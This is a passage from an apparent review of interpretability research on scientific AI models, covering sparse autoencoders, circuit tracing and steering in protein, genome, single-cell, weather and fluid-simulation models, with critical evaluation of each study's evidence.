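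For each feature, the researchers took the protein that activated it most and tested whether the feature could identify other members of that protein's family. They called the feature family-specific if its F1 score was above 0.7. Family-specific features were most common in the early and middle layers. Their number rose when the researchers allowed the SAE fewer active features at a time or gave it a larger dictionary, so the proportion of family-specific features depends on the SAE's settings as well as on ESM-2.

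Adams and colleagues then trained linear probes on SAE features instead of raw activations. The probes predicted a protein's local structure, where in a cell it ends up, how much heat it withstands, and whether a hamster cell line can produce it. They were about as accurate as ordinary probes, and more accurate on local structure in most layers. Their main advantage is that each weight corresponds to a feature, so a researcher can look up what the probe relies on.

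Several of the probes relied on crude cues. A probe for helices in an early layer gave its largest weight to a feature for proline, an amino acid that often occurs where a helix ends. In the middle layers, the probe for heat resistance mostly used the presence or absence of particular amino acids. An ordinary probe could have reached similar accuracy without revealing either shortcut.

The probe for proteins that enter the cell nucleus relied on features for known nuclear localisation signals, the stretches of sequence that direct a protein there. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists had not known about these signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis. That is plausible, but the researchers chose which layers to discuss partly because the features there were easy to interpret, so we can't tell from these examples how often a heavily weighted feature leads to a real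 mechanism. One feature that helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane is active on runs of alanine, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest the cause may be biased data, a flaw in the SAE or ESM-2, or undiscovered biology.

SAEs decompose one activation at a time, so they may also miss information spread over several positions. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a LessWrong post about a different protein model, compares the activations at every pair of positions. It suggests that the model represents a helix as a pattern that repeats along the chain rather than as a single direction. A researcher would have to find all the relevant SAE features to reconstruct such a pattern.

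### Circuits from cross-layer transcoders

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) applied a newer method from language models to the small ESM-2 that Simon and Zou had studied. Their system, ProtoMech, replaces all six MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to later layers as well as their own.

They tested the replacement on two tasks. In one, a probe on the final layer predicts whether a protein belongs to a given family. In the other, a probe predicts how well mutated proteins work, and the score is the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. For each task, they ranked the features by their estimated effect on the probe and added them in small batches to build a circuit. They used transcoders trained separately for each layer as the baseline.

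| Model | Family (F1) | Function (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Tsui and colleagues report that the circuits recover 79 per cent of the original performance on families and 74 per cent on function, using about 150 to 170 features on average, or less than 1 per cent of the total. The search stopped once a circuit reached 70 per cent, so these percentages partly reflect the procedure. A longer search might have recovered more of the performance by using more features.

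The larger qualification is that the researchers copied the output of every attention head from the original network during these tests. When the replacement computed attention from its own reconstructions, errors built up from layer to layer and performance fell substantially. Attention moves information between positions, and proteins depend heavily on relationships between distant positions. ProtoMech's circuits therefore describe what the MLP layers do after the original network's attention has moved that information.

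The researchers also increased the activation of features in the function circuits to design new protein variants. ProtoMech produced the best variant in five of seven cases, but its lead over the per-layer transcoders was small in three of those five, and in a fourth their scores were equal to two decimal places. Another neural network scored the variants, so the result also depends on that network's accuracy. *AI as biology's digital microscope* gives a clearer example using single mutations. In its circuit for the protein GB1, a helpful mutation activates an additional feature related to stability, while a mutation that destroys the protein's function turns off most of the circuit.

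### Inexact repeats and induction heads

Language models contain induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated passage by copying. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". Many proteins also contain repeated segments, but evolution alters the copies. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C handle exact and inexact repeats.

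The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy of a repeated segment and had each model predict it. Both models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when the copies were identical, whether the sequence was natural or random. When up to half of the segment differed between copies, accuracy was about 79 per cent. The researchers then replaced each amino acid in the other copy with the one that most readily replaces it in evolution, and estimated which model components caused the prediction to change.

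They measured a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − altered) / (full − altered)

Each term is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. "Full" comes from running the intact model on the original sequence, "altered" from running it on the altered sequence, and "circuit" from keeping only the circuit's activations from the original. If these values were −0.2, −2.2 and −0.5, the faithfulness would be 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, the level Pomerants and colleagues required. In ESM-3, about 14 per cent of components were enough for exact repeats and 17 per cent for inexact ones. The circuit for inexact repeats also worked on exact ones, but not the reverse.

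Of the 149 attention heads that appeared consistently in ESM-3's circuit for inexact repeats, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads. In the early layers, the fixed-distance heads gather information about the neighbours of the hidden amino acid. The induction heads in the middle layers then attend to the matching position in the other copy and pass on what is there. Language models trained on text also use both kinds of head to complete repeats. The heads that favour particular amino acids are specific to proteins, as are neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. These neurons might help the model treat two segments as copies despite their differences.

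Induction heads therefore do not depend on human language. ESM-C learned only from protein sequences. ESM-3 also learned from structures and functional annotations, which involve some human judgement, but both models use a similar mechanism. The main difference is that ESM-3 also uses neurons sensitive to local structure.

The researchers tested only cases where the hidden amino acid was the same in both copies, so copying always gave the right answer, and they analysed only the cases that the models got right. Both models did poorly when one copy had gained or lost amino acids.

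Pomerants and colleagues found many neurons they could interpret directly, which seems to conflict with InterPLM. But the two studies use "neuron" to mean different things. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou examined the 320 numbers that a layer outputs, each of which is a sum of results from many components. Pomerants and colleagues examined units inside the MLP layers. Whether neurons can be interpreted directly may therefore depend on which kind a researcher examines.

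### Motifs and domains in contact prediction

Protein models can also help predict which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) traces how ESM-2 does this for two proteins, using an abrupt change in the model's predictions that earlier researchers had noticed. When most of the bacterial enzyme MetXA is hidden, the model recovers almost none of the contacts between two distant segments, scoring 0.02. Revealing two more amino acids raises the score to 0.58. This gives two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs, as with the altered chess positions used on Leela.

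The researchers patched SAE features from Adams and colleagues' work at each position in the chain. To keep 70 per cent of the higher score, they needed to preserve only 2,401 of the millions of feature-position combinations, or 0.022 per cent. For the other protein, a DNA topoisomerase, they needed only 0.015 per cent.

In layer 4, Nainani and colleagues found features for very short motifs. One is active two places before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it switched on only when they revealed that isoleucine. Layers 8 and 12 contain features for whole domains. Blocking the paths from the motif features weakened the domain features, so they conclude that detecting motifs allows the network to recognise a domain, which helps it predict contacts.

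Some of the computation lies outside the SAE features. The researchers left in place the part of each activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. In layer 8 of the topoisomerase, they set every feature to its value from the low-scoring input and kept only this unreconstructed part from the high-scoring one. The score was still 0.59, close to the target of about 0.60. This left the features at that layer almost nothing to explain, so the researchers excluded the layer from their analysis.

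Nainani and colleagues checked their feature names on a much larger set of proteins. For 18 of 23 domain features, a protein with the named domain had at least a 95 per cent chance of activating the feature more strongly than a protein without it. Yet most of the important domain features in MetXA are named after domains that MetXA lacks. In layer 8, removing the one feature that matched MetXA's own domain eliminated 9.5 per cent of the score that the features had to explain, and removing four others eliminated 38 per cent, or 9.5 per cent each. The researchers suggest that the model compares the protein with related folds. The names may also be too narrow, since they come from the proteins that activate each feature most strongly, and the feature may represent something broader that MetXA shares with them.

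## Models of genomes and of single cells

A cell stores the instructions for its proteins in DNA and uses only some of them at any moment. Genome models learn from DNA sequences, and single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes individual cells are using. Both kinds of data, like protein sequences, are measurements of nature that people selected. The quality of the ground truth varies. Biologists have good estimates of how bacterial species are related, but only a partial map of which genes control which others.

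### Evo 2 and the BatchTopK autoencoder

Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The letters A, C, G and T stand for nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the training data contained 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, and the model can take a million nucleotides as input.

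Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the institute to train SAEs on several layers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes the layer 26 SAE, which uses BatchTopK, a variant of the top-k rule. BatchTopK pools the feature strengths from a batch of *B* activations and keeps the *kB* largest, rather than keeping the *k* largest for each activation. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch has three nucleotides, so that six strengths are kept. Four might belong to a nucleotide at the edge of a gene, and one to each of two less informative nucleotides. The ordinary rule would keep two for each nucleotide, dropping two features from the first and adding one of little use to each of the others. Goodfire found that BatchTopK gave a lower training loss than a standard SAE, with features that looked just as clear.

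Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection, so the layer is a poor guide to how much of Evo 2 is interpretable. It is also late in the network, which has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 needs few layers to turn biological features into a prediction because there are only a handful of possible tokens.

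Some of the features mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that code for protein, and introns, the stretches between them. Others mark whole coding sequences, RNA molecules that help build proteins, and DNA that came from viruses. Still others mark helices and sheets, which are shapes in the folded protein and not in the DNA. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, Goodfire compared these features with a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, another neural network.

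For a larger check, Goodfire compared features with known biological annotations using the domain-based F1 score from InterPLM. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features on 100 bacterial genomes and reports very high F1 scores for many of the features. The score is lenient for long regions, as it is with proteins, and some regions of viral DNA are tens of thousands of nucleotides long.

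Goodfire has also trained a probe on Evo 2's activations to tell harmful mutations from harmless ones. Goodfire reports that the probe scored 0.997 on 839,000 variants from the ClinVar database. A score of 1 would mean it ranked every harmful variant above every harmless one. Steering is less advanced. Goodfire reports early signs that features can guide the design of new proteins, but says this is much harder than steering a language model.

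### An independent test of the prophage feature

The SAE's feature 19746 responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it was noisy, or active mainly outside the prophages.

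After smoothing the signal and merging nearby detections, the researchers scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The SAE was trained without labels, so coming close to the classifier is a good result. But anyone who had seen only the clean examples would expect the feature to work much more consistently.

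The reference data had errors too. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two detection models had flagged but the reference set did not list. They judged 22 to be likely prophages, so the scoring had penalised some correct detections.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tested whether Evo 2 represents how species are related. Information about the species should help Evo 2 predict the next nucleotide, because species differ in which DNA patterns are common. The ground truth came from the evolutionary tree of bacteria in the Genome Taxonomy Database. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how many mutations separate their versions of 120 shared genes.

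To look for a representation of ancestry in Evo 2, Goodfire gave the model random stretches of 4,000 nucleotides from each of more than 2,400 species, covering about 5 per cent of each genome. It did not compare the same gene across species, because related species have similar versions of a gene, and the activations would be similar even if the model represented nothing about ancestry. Goodfire recorded the activations at layer 24, where probes for taxonomic groups worked best. For each species, it averaged them over the last 2,000 nucleotides of every stretch, so that the model always had some context. Averaging cancels what is particular to one stretch and leaves what the stretches of a genome have in common.

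Each species is now one point in activation space, and the points lie near a curved surface, or manifold. Because of the curvature, the direct angle between two species can misrepresent how closely they are related. For example, suppose seven species sit 40 degrees apart along a circular arc from 0 to 240 degrees, and each step represents the same amount of evolution. The first and fourth species are three steps and 120 degrees apart. The first and last are six steps apart, but the direct angle between them is also 120 degrees, because the arc bends back towards its start. Measuring along the arc gives 120 degrees for the first pair and 240 for the second, which correctly places the second pair twice as far apart.

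Goodfire measured distance along the surface itself by connecting each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that linked all the species into one network. It then found the shortest route between each pair of species and added up the angles along it. These route lengths rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance. The exceptions were the largest distances, which almost always involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

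Goodfire then looked for a flat version of the tree by training a linear projection from the activations into a smaller space where the angle between two species would directly predict their evolutionary distance. Ten dimensions were enough for a correlation of 0.98, and they accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in the species averages. When Goodfire left entire branches of the tree out of training, the correlation on those branches was about 0.9.

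Evo 2 may place species correctly by tracking how often short nucleotide combinations occur, without representing ancestry. Related bacteria use these combinations in similar proportions, and Goodfire could predict positions in the ten-dimensional space from the frequencies of combinations up to four letters long, with a correlation of about 0.9. Even a network with random weights might preserve some of these frequencies, but the study does not report that comparison. Goodfire also did not alter a species' position to see whether Evo 2's predictions changed, so the evidence that the model uses this map is indirect.

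### Concepts that need more than one direction

Probes, steering and SAEs usually treat a concept as a single direction that is present to a greater or lesser degree. This suits a concept like "king in check" much better than the relationships among 2,400 species, where the information is in how far apart the species are.

An SAE could cover the surface with many features, each active for one group of bacteria. A researcher would see sensible labels, such as one for each family, but not which families are closely related. Goodfire says that SAEs do not capture manifolds well, although it did not test one on this manifold. Researchers have found similar structures in language models, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, so the problem is not limited to DNA models.

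The flat version makes the problem less severe, because linear methods can recover most of the tree if they look for a ten-dimensional space instead of a line. Finding that space without knowing the answer is still difficult. Goodfire describes the work as requiring substantial manual effort, and it trained its projection on the true evolutionary distances. Such distances would not be available for a concept that nobody has measured.

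### Feature atlases for Geneformer and scGPT

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of that gene, and laboratories can count these copies in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on such counts from at least 30 million cells each. Both models use genes as tokens and learn to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest.

The most extensive interpretability work on these models is a set of three preprints from March 2026 by Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen, who also presented them on the forum LessWrong. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a top-k SAE on every layer of both models and obtained about 107,000 features.

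The total of 82,525 features mostly reflects the number of layers and the size of the SAEs. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 features on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, which makes 82,944 features, of which 419 were never active. Each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, so each SAE has 4 times as many features as its layer has dimensions, a ratio he chose. He writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times, but this counts the features of all 18 layers against the dimensions of one.

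To label a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than expected by chance. The groups came from five databases of biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. For example, one feature whose top genes included *MKI67*, *TOP2A* and *CDK1* matched cell division. Overall, 52 per cent of features in Geneformer and 31 per cent in scGPT matched at least one group, with the share in individual layers ranging from 29 to 59 per cent. In Geneformer the share was highest in the first layers, fell to 45 per cent in the middle and then partly recovered.

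These matches show that the features are biologically organised, but not how much of that organisation the networks learned. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so an SAE trained directly on the raw counts might also find some of these groups. InterPLM addressed this by repeating its analysis on a network with shuffled weights. Kendiukhov instead compared his features with the 50 main axes of variation in each layer, and found that 99.8 per cent did not line up with any of them. Very few could have lined up, because there were thousands of nearly perpendicular features and only 50 axes.

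The causal evidence is better for Geneformer than for scGPT. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-labelled features from Geneformer one at a time and measured the effect on its predictions. The median feature affected the genes in its labelled group 2.36 times as much as other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so the effect was about the same on both sets of genes. He thinks the scGPT result was weakened because he had not saved the original gene activity and used the same placeholder value for every gene.

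### Tracing selected features, then all of them

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines how features in Geneformer affect each other. Kendiukhov chose 30 well-labelled features in each of four layers, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded which features in later layers changed. He found 52,116 connections. For instance, removing a DNA repair feature in the first layer weakened a DNA damage feature in the next layer and a cell division feature five layers after that. This circuit is biologically plausible because cells with damaged DNA stop dividing.

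Of the connections between two labelled features, 53 per cent joined features that shared at least one label. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance because the databases contain thousands of terms. However, some pairs shared more than 100 terms, and features with that many labels can easily have one in common by chance. A fairer baseline would be how often randomly paired features share a label.

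Starting from labelled features also limits what a trace can find. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 features in one layer that were active often enough to test. It found 1,393,850 connections, which were very unevenly distributed. Only 72 features had more than 1,000 each, and eight of the 20 most connected features, or hubs, had no biological label.

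Kendiukhov says the exhaustive trace overturned several conclusions from the selective one. The selective trace could not have included those eight hubs, because it sampled only labelled features, so a researcher relying on it would have seen only familiar biology in the network.

On LessWrong he goes further and says that the most important features are disproportionately unlabelled, but his own numbers contradict this. Eight of the 20 hubs have no label, which is about what chance would produce, since 46 per cent of all 4,065 features are unlabelled. The preprint also reports that labels do not predict how connected a feature is. Annotation bias is still a problem because it hides nearly half of the network, but it affects hubs no more than other features.

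It is also hard to tell how much the other findings changed. The average number of connections per feature fell from 1,737 to 343, but the exhaustive trace used 20 cells per feature instead of 200 and measured three later layers instead of 12. One of the two preprints attributes the earlier 52,116 connections to 120 features, and the other attributes them to 30.

In the same preprint, Kendiukhov tested combinations of three features. Removing all three had, on average, 59 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. He interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the network has no circuits that need several features at once. The opposite conclusion seems more likely, as the hypothetical circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. If a later feature needs both A and B, removing both does no more than removing one, so the combined effect is half the sum. If either is enough, the combined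 effect is larger than the sum. His result looks more like the first case. It may also have a simpler cause, since the three features came from successive layers and removing the earliest may already weaken the other two.

In a small steering experiment, he amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and checked whether this made the model's predictions for immature cells more like those for mature cells. All three features in the last layer had this effect, though it was tiny. Most of the features in earlier layers had the opposite effect. A feature's correlation with a property is therefore a poor guide to what amplifying that feature will do.

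### What the single-cell models miss

Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. An accurate model of a cell would represent which genes each factor controls, but these relationships are hard to learn from gene activity alone. If factor A switches on genes B and C, the activity of B and C will rise and fall together across cells. A model can then predict C from B very well, even though changing B in a real cell would not affect C.

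Kendiukhov tested this by running Geneformer on data from an experiment that turned down individual genes in living cells, then looking for features that had changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them. Geneformer's features therefore reflect that a cell has changed, but generally not which genes the transcription factor controls.

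To test whether the SAE was the problem, he trained another on a wider range of tissues. The count rose to 5 of 48, but the five included none of the original three, which suggests that most of these matches are noise. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. The list of known targets could also explain the low count, because he acknowledges that it covers only a fraction of the real ones.

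Other evidence supports his conclusion, however. When Kendiukhov compared his circuits with the same kind of experiment, they predicted the right direction of change 56.4 per cent of the time, little better than chance. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites work in which single-cell models did not outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. The paper concludes more generally that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*". If a network has learned only correlations, no method for reading its activations will extract a mechanism from it.

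### An attribution study with simulated genes

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used a different method, which works backwards through the network from a prediction and divides the output among the inputs that contributed to it. This gives each gene a positive or negative relevance score. When models identified types of blood and brain cells, the high-scoring genes matched biologists' markers much better than a simple ranking by gene activity did. For closely related types of blood cell, the match was better when the model's answer was right. Some of the models in this part of the study had started as ordinary language models, so they had also learned from human text.

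The researchers decided that real data could not reliably show how genes regulate each other, so they simulated cells with 128 genes, using equations that specified exactly which genes affect which. They trained a new copy of scGPT on 8 million of these cells, then trained it together with a second network to predict what happens when one gene is altered.

One type of relevance score identified direct connections between genes slightly but reliably better than chance. It did not show whether a gene raised or lowered another's activity. A second type did about as well as looking at which genes the model predicted would change, so looking inside the network added little in that test.

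In the most useful experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated a biologist's incomplete knowledge by revealing the true connections only for the six genes that responded most strongly to each alteration. The scores recovered these connections much better than they recovered randomly chosen targets. But when the researchers scrambled the network while keeping each gene's number of connections the same, the scores matched the true network no better than the scrambled ones. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly, without distinguishing the ones that the altered gene controls directly. With real cells and a partial database, a researcher who made only the comparison with random targets could have wrongly concluded that the scores identified direct control.

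### Biology as a testbed

Kendiukhov argues on LessWrong that biological models are probably the best real testbed for interpretability, because researchers can check their findings against decades of experiments, databases of pathways, and measurements of the effects of switching off a gene. Researchers who find a circuit in a language model often have no outside fact to compare it with.

His own work supports part of this argument. He could state in advance what a model of gene regulation should contain, check that against experiments on living cells, and get a clear negative result. Few interpretations of language models are put to a test that could disprove them so clearly. The evolutionary tree is an even better case because Goodfire could get a number from it for every pair of species.

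A testbed for interpretability methods has to let researchers tell whether a method failed or the model never learned what they were looking for. Othello-GPT almost never makes an illegal move, so it must track something close to the board, and an SAE that fails to find the board has probably missed it. There is no such assurance that Geneformer has learned gene regulation. When its features don't match the known targets, the SAE may be poor, the model may not have learned the regulation, or the database may be incomplete, and it took several further experiments to show which was most likely.

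The ground truth is also weakest for the questions biologists most want to answer. It is good for bacterial ancestry and fairly good for prophages, but so poor for gene regulation that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to simulate it. Their simulation serves the same purpose as the random games used to train Othello-GPT. It provides complete answers and needs no human labels beyond the equations, but it is much simpler than a cell.

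Kendiukhov's claim is therefore reasonable as a comparison with language, and for features that match something biologists have measured well. Board games are still better for grading a new method. Much of the human input in biology consists of gene names, pathway databases and expert review. A science-only AI could use these because they describe cells, not people.

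## Weather and fluid-dynamics models

The equations for how air and water move are well established, whereas biologists have only partial lists of what a protein or genome model should contain. Researchers can use these equations to check whether a model's output is physically possible, even without labels. Traditional forecasting systems have the equations programmed in, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) points out that AI weather models learn only to reproduce a dataset, so they may predict the weather using quantities that aren't in any textbook.

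### Fields instead of tokens

GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a dataset that combines past observations with a physical model to estimate the weather everywhere on Earth. GraphCast transfers its input to a mesh of 40,962 nodes that covers the globe, and its 16 layers then pass information between connected nodes. At each layer, every node has an activation of 512 numbers.

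A node in a weather model plays the same role as a board square in Leela, so the same SAE design can decompose each node's activation. But a feature's strength across all the nodes forms a world map, which researchers compare with maps of wind, rain or pressure.

Labels for probes are harder to define for weather than for chess, because a storm has no exact edge, while a square either holds a knight or does not. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, note that specialists disagree even about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) similarly notes that SAE features here must capture continuous dynamics instead of discrete concepts.

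Activation patching is also harder in weather models. A researcher can add a pawn to a chess position without changing the other squares, but deleting a storm's low pressure from a weather map would leave winds circling without the pressure difference that sustains them, a state that never occurs in the training data. The main studies therefore change the strength of a feature or direction instead of copying activations between inputs. They also measure effects across whole maps instead of on a single probability, and in a long forecast the effect of a small change can grow at every step.

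### Cyclone features in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather and trained SAEs on layer 8. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any node. They tested only one of its features by intervention:

| Feature | Evidence for its meaning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclones | Match with labelled maps | Strengthened and weakened during forecasts |
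| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Match with labelled maps | None |
| Arctic and Antarctic sea ice | Match with published ice extents | None |
| Tropical rain belt, rainforests, desert heating | Resemblance to known patterns | None |

The labelled maps came from a crowdsourcing project, so the cyclone test depends on human judgement. For each feature, a small probe used only that feature to predict whether a node was inside a cyclone. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. This shows that no single neuron represents cyclones, but a linear probe on all 512 neurons would be a harder test for the SAE. For atmospheric rivers, the best neuron scored 0.30, competitive with the SAEs. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern holds the weather in place.

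Some SAE features correlate with sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on it. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other variables, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. The features might instead track cold air, since GraphCast does receive air temperature data. A yearly cycle is also weak evidence, because SAE features from a GraphCast with random weights had daily and seasonal cycles too.

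MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the cyclone feature by 1 + γ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. They did not change the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct. Raising γ strengthened the storm's winds and lowered its central pressure, while lowering γ did the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest value made it grow unphysically.

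They then checked the altered storms against physical laws. Around the eye of a cyclone, wind and pressure must approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* is the distance from the eye, *v* is the speed of the wind around it, *g* is gravity and *f* represents the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 40 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, and *f* is 0.00007 per second, the pressure surface must rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind is 10 per cent faster, the slope must be about 20 per cent steeper. An intervention that strengthened only the wind would break this balance.

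The balance held for moderate values of γ. The forecasts also largely conserved mass and kept the air's weight in balance with its pressure. These checks need no human labels and are much stricter than judging whether the storm looks realistic. But GraphCast has eight more layers after the intervention, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that those layers may correct an unrealistic change. If so, the test is better evidence about the later layers than about how completely the feature represents a cyclone.

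### Controls, corrections and grid-locked features

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same SAE to study seven rapidly intensifying storms. They chose one feature associated with convection, the rise of warm air, and one associated with vorticity, the local rotation of the air. Setting each feature to the level it usually has on storm-free days reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Other features that were active equally often changed it by less than 0.1 hPa, so the effect is specific to the chosen features.

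GraphCast usually underestimates how fast such storms intensify, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the features. With the best setting for each storm, the median error in central pressure fell by 51 per cent for convection and 42 per cent for vorticity. A forecaster could not know the best setting in advance. When Gu and Last chose it using only the other six storms, the results were less impressive:

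| Forecast | Median error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 |
| Convection feature strengthened | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature strengthened | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | 2.3 |

The statistical correction adds GraphCast's average error on the other six storms to the forecast and uses no interpretability. The vorticity feature did about as well and also shows where in the network the error could be corrected. The equations of motion may be known, but the ERA5 reference values are still estimates of what the atmosphere did, and they underestimate the depth of these seven storms by more than 40 hPa.

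Some features in GraphCast are active at the same mesh nodes regardless of the weather. If a researcher shifts all the weather 90 degrees around the globe, these grid-locked features stay where they are. MacMillan and Ouellette considered them undesirable for interpretation because they reflect the model's architecture. However, when Gu and Last removed one of them, the error in two-day forecasts of a standard measure of global pressure patterns rose by 19 per cent. Removing a land-related feature with similar coverage had almost no effect.

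A researcher who kept only the physically meaningful features would therefore miss one that the forecast depends on. The 19 per cent may be an overestimate, because later layers normally never receive an activation without this feature. Many other grid-locked features mattered less.

SAEs trained on the same layer may not find the same features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on layer 8 from different random starting points and compared their features with records of 205 cyclones. The F1 score of the feature that best matched cyclone positions ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. In one SAE, a different feature best matched the pressure pattern. The general arrangement recurred, with each property of a cyclone involving several features and some features reflecting both position and pressure. In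 deeper layers, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position, as one would expect as GraphCast turns the present state into a forecast.

### Steering simulated fluids

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on numerical simulations to predict how fluids, plasmas and other physical systems change over time. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in Walrus's activations that correspond to physical concepts.

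They started with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Some simulations developed vortices, while others stayed smooth. The researchers recorded activations in the last block before the network's output stage, put them on a common scale and averaged each group. The concept direction is the difference:

Δ = (mean activation with vortices) − (mean activation without vortices)

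In a new simulation, they added this direction at a strength α and then rescaled the activation to its original length. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the group averages were (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3), Δ would be (1, 0). With α at 0.5, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) first becomes (1.1, 0.8). Rescaling it to its original length of 1 gives (0.81, 0.59), which points more towards the vortex group.

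Subtracting the direction gradually removed two large vortices and left a smooth flow. But Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so an intervention that merely suppressed all change could also have produced this result by preserving the smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices formed. This is better evidence because suppressing change could not create vortices.

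The same method gave a diffusion direction that blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids. The researchers computed another direction from identical simulations sampled at different frame rates, and this one made vortices form earlier or later.

Fear and colleagues averaged each direction over all locations so that they could use it in physical systems with grids of different shapes. In fluid heated from below, the vortex direction increased convection. In a simulation of colliding gases, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where physicists would expect vortices. The speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. Surprisingly, adding the vortex direction also turned small travelling spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction that contains no moving fluid.

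Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract concept of rotation. The chemical result only weakly supports this, because the same reaction produces spirals under other settings. The intervention may just have shifted Walrus from one familiar pattern to another. Adding random directions of the same size would help show whether the spirals depend on the vortex direction.

The researchers judged these effects mostly by looking at images, and they leave open whether the altered flows are physically realistic, though some clearly were not. When they kept the direction's separate values for each location, subtracting it inverted the pressure field instead of flattening it. Flows that were far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that the pressure and velocity fields became badly distorted. In an incompressible flow, as much fluid must leave any small region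 as enters it. Fear and colleagues could have calculated how far each altered flow violated this rule, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for mass conservation in GraphCast.

### What went wrong with an SAE on Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of Walrus and tested it on the same kind of shear flow. The SAE had 22,528 features, too many to inspect by hand, so they chose which to examine by ranking them on how closely each one's total activity followed enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole flow.

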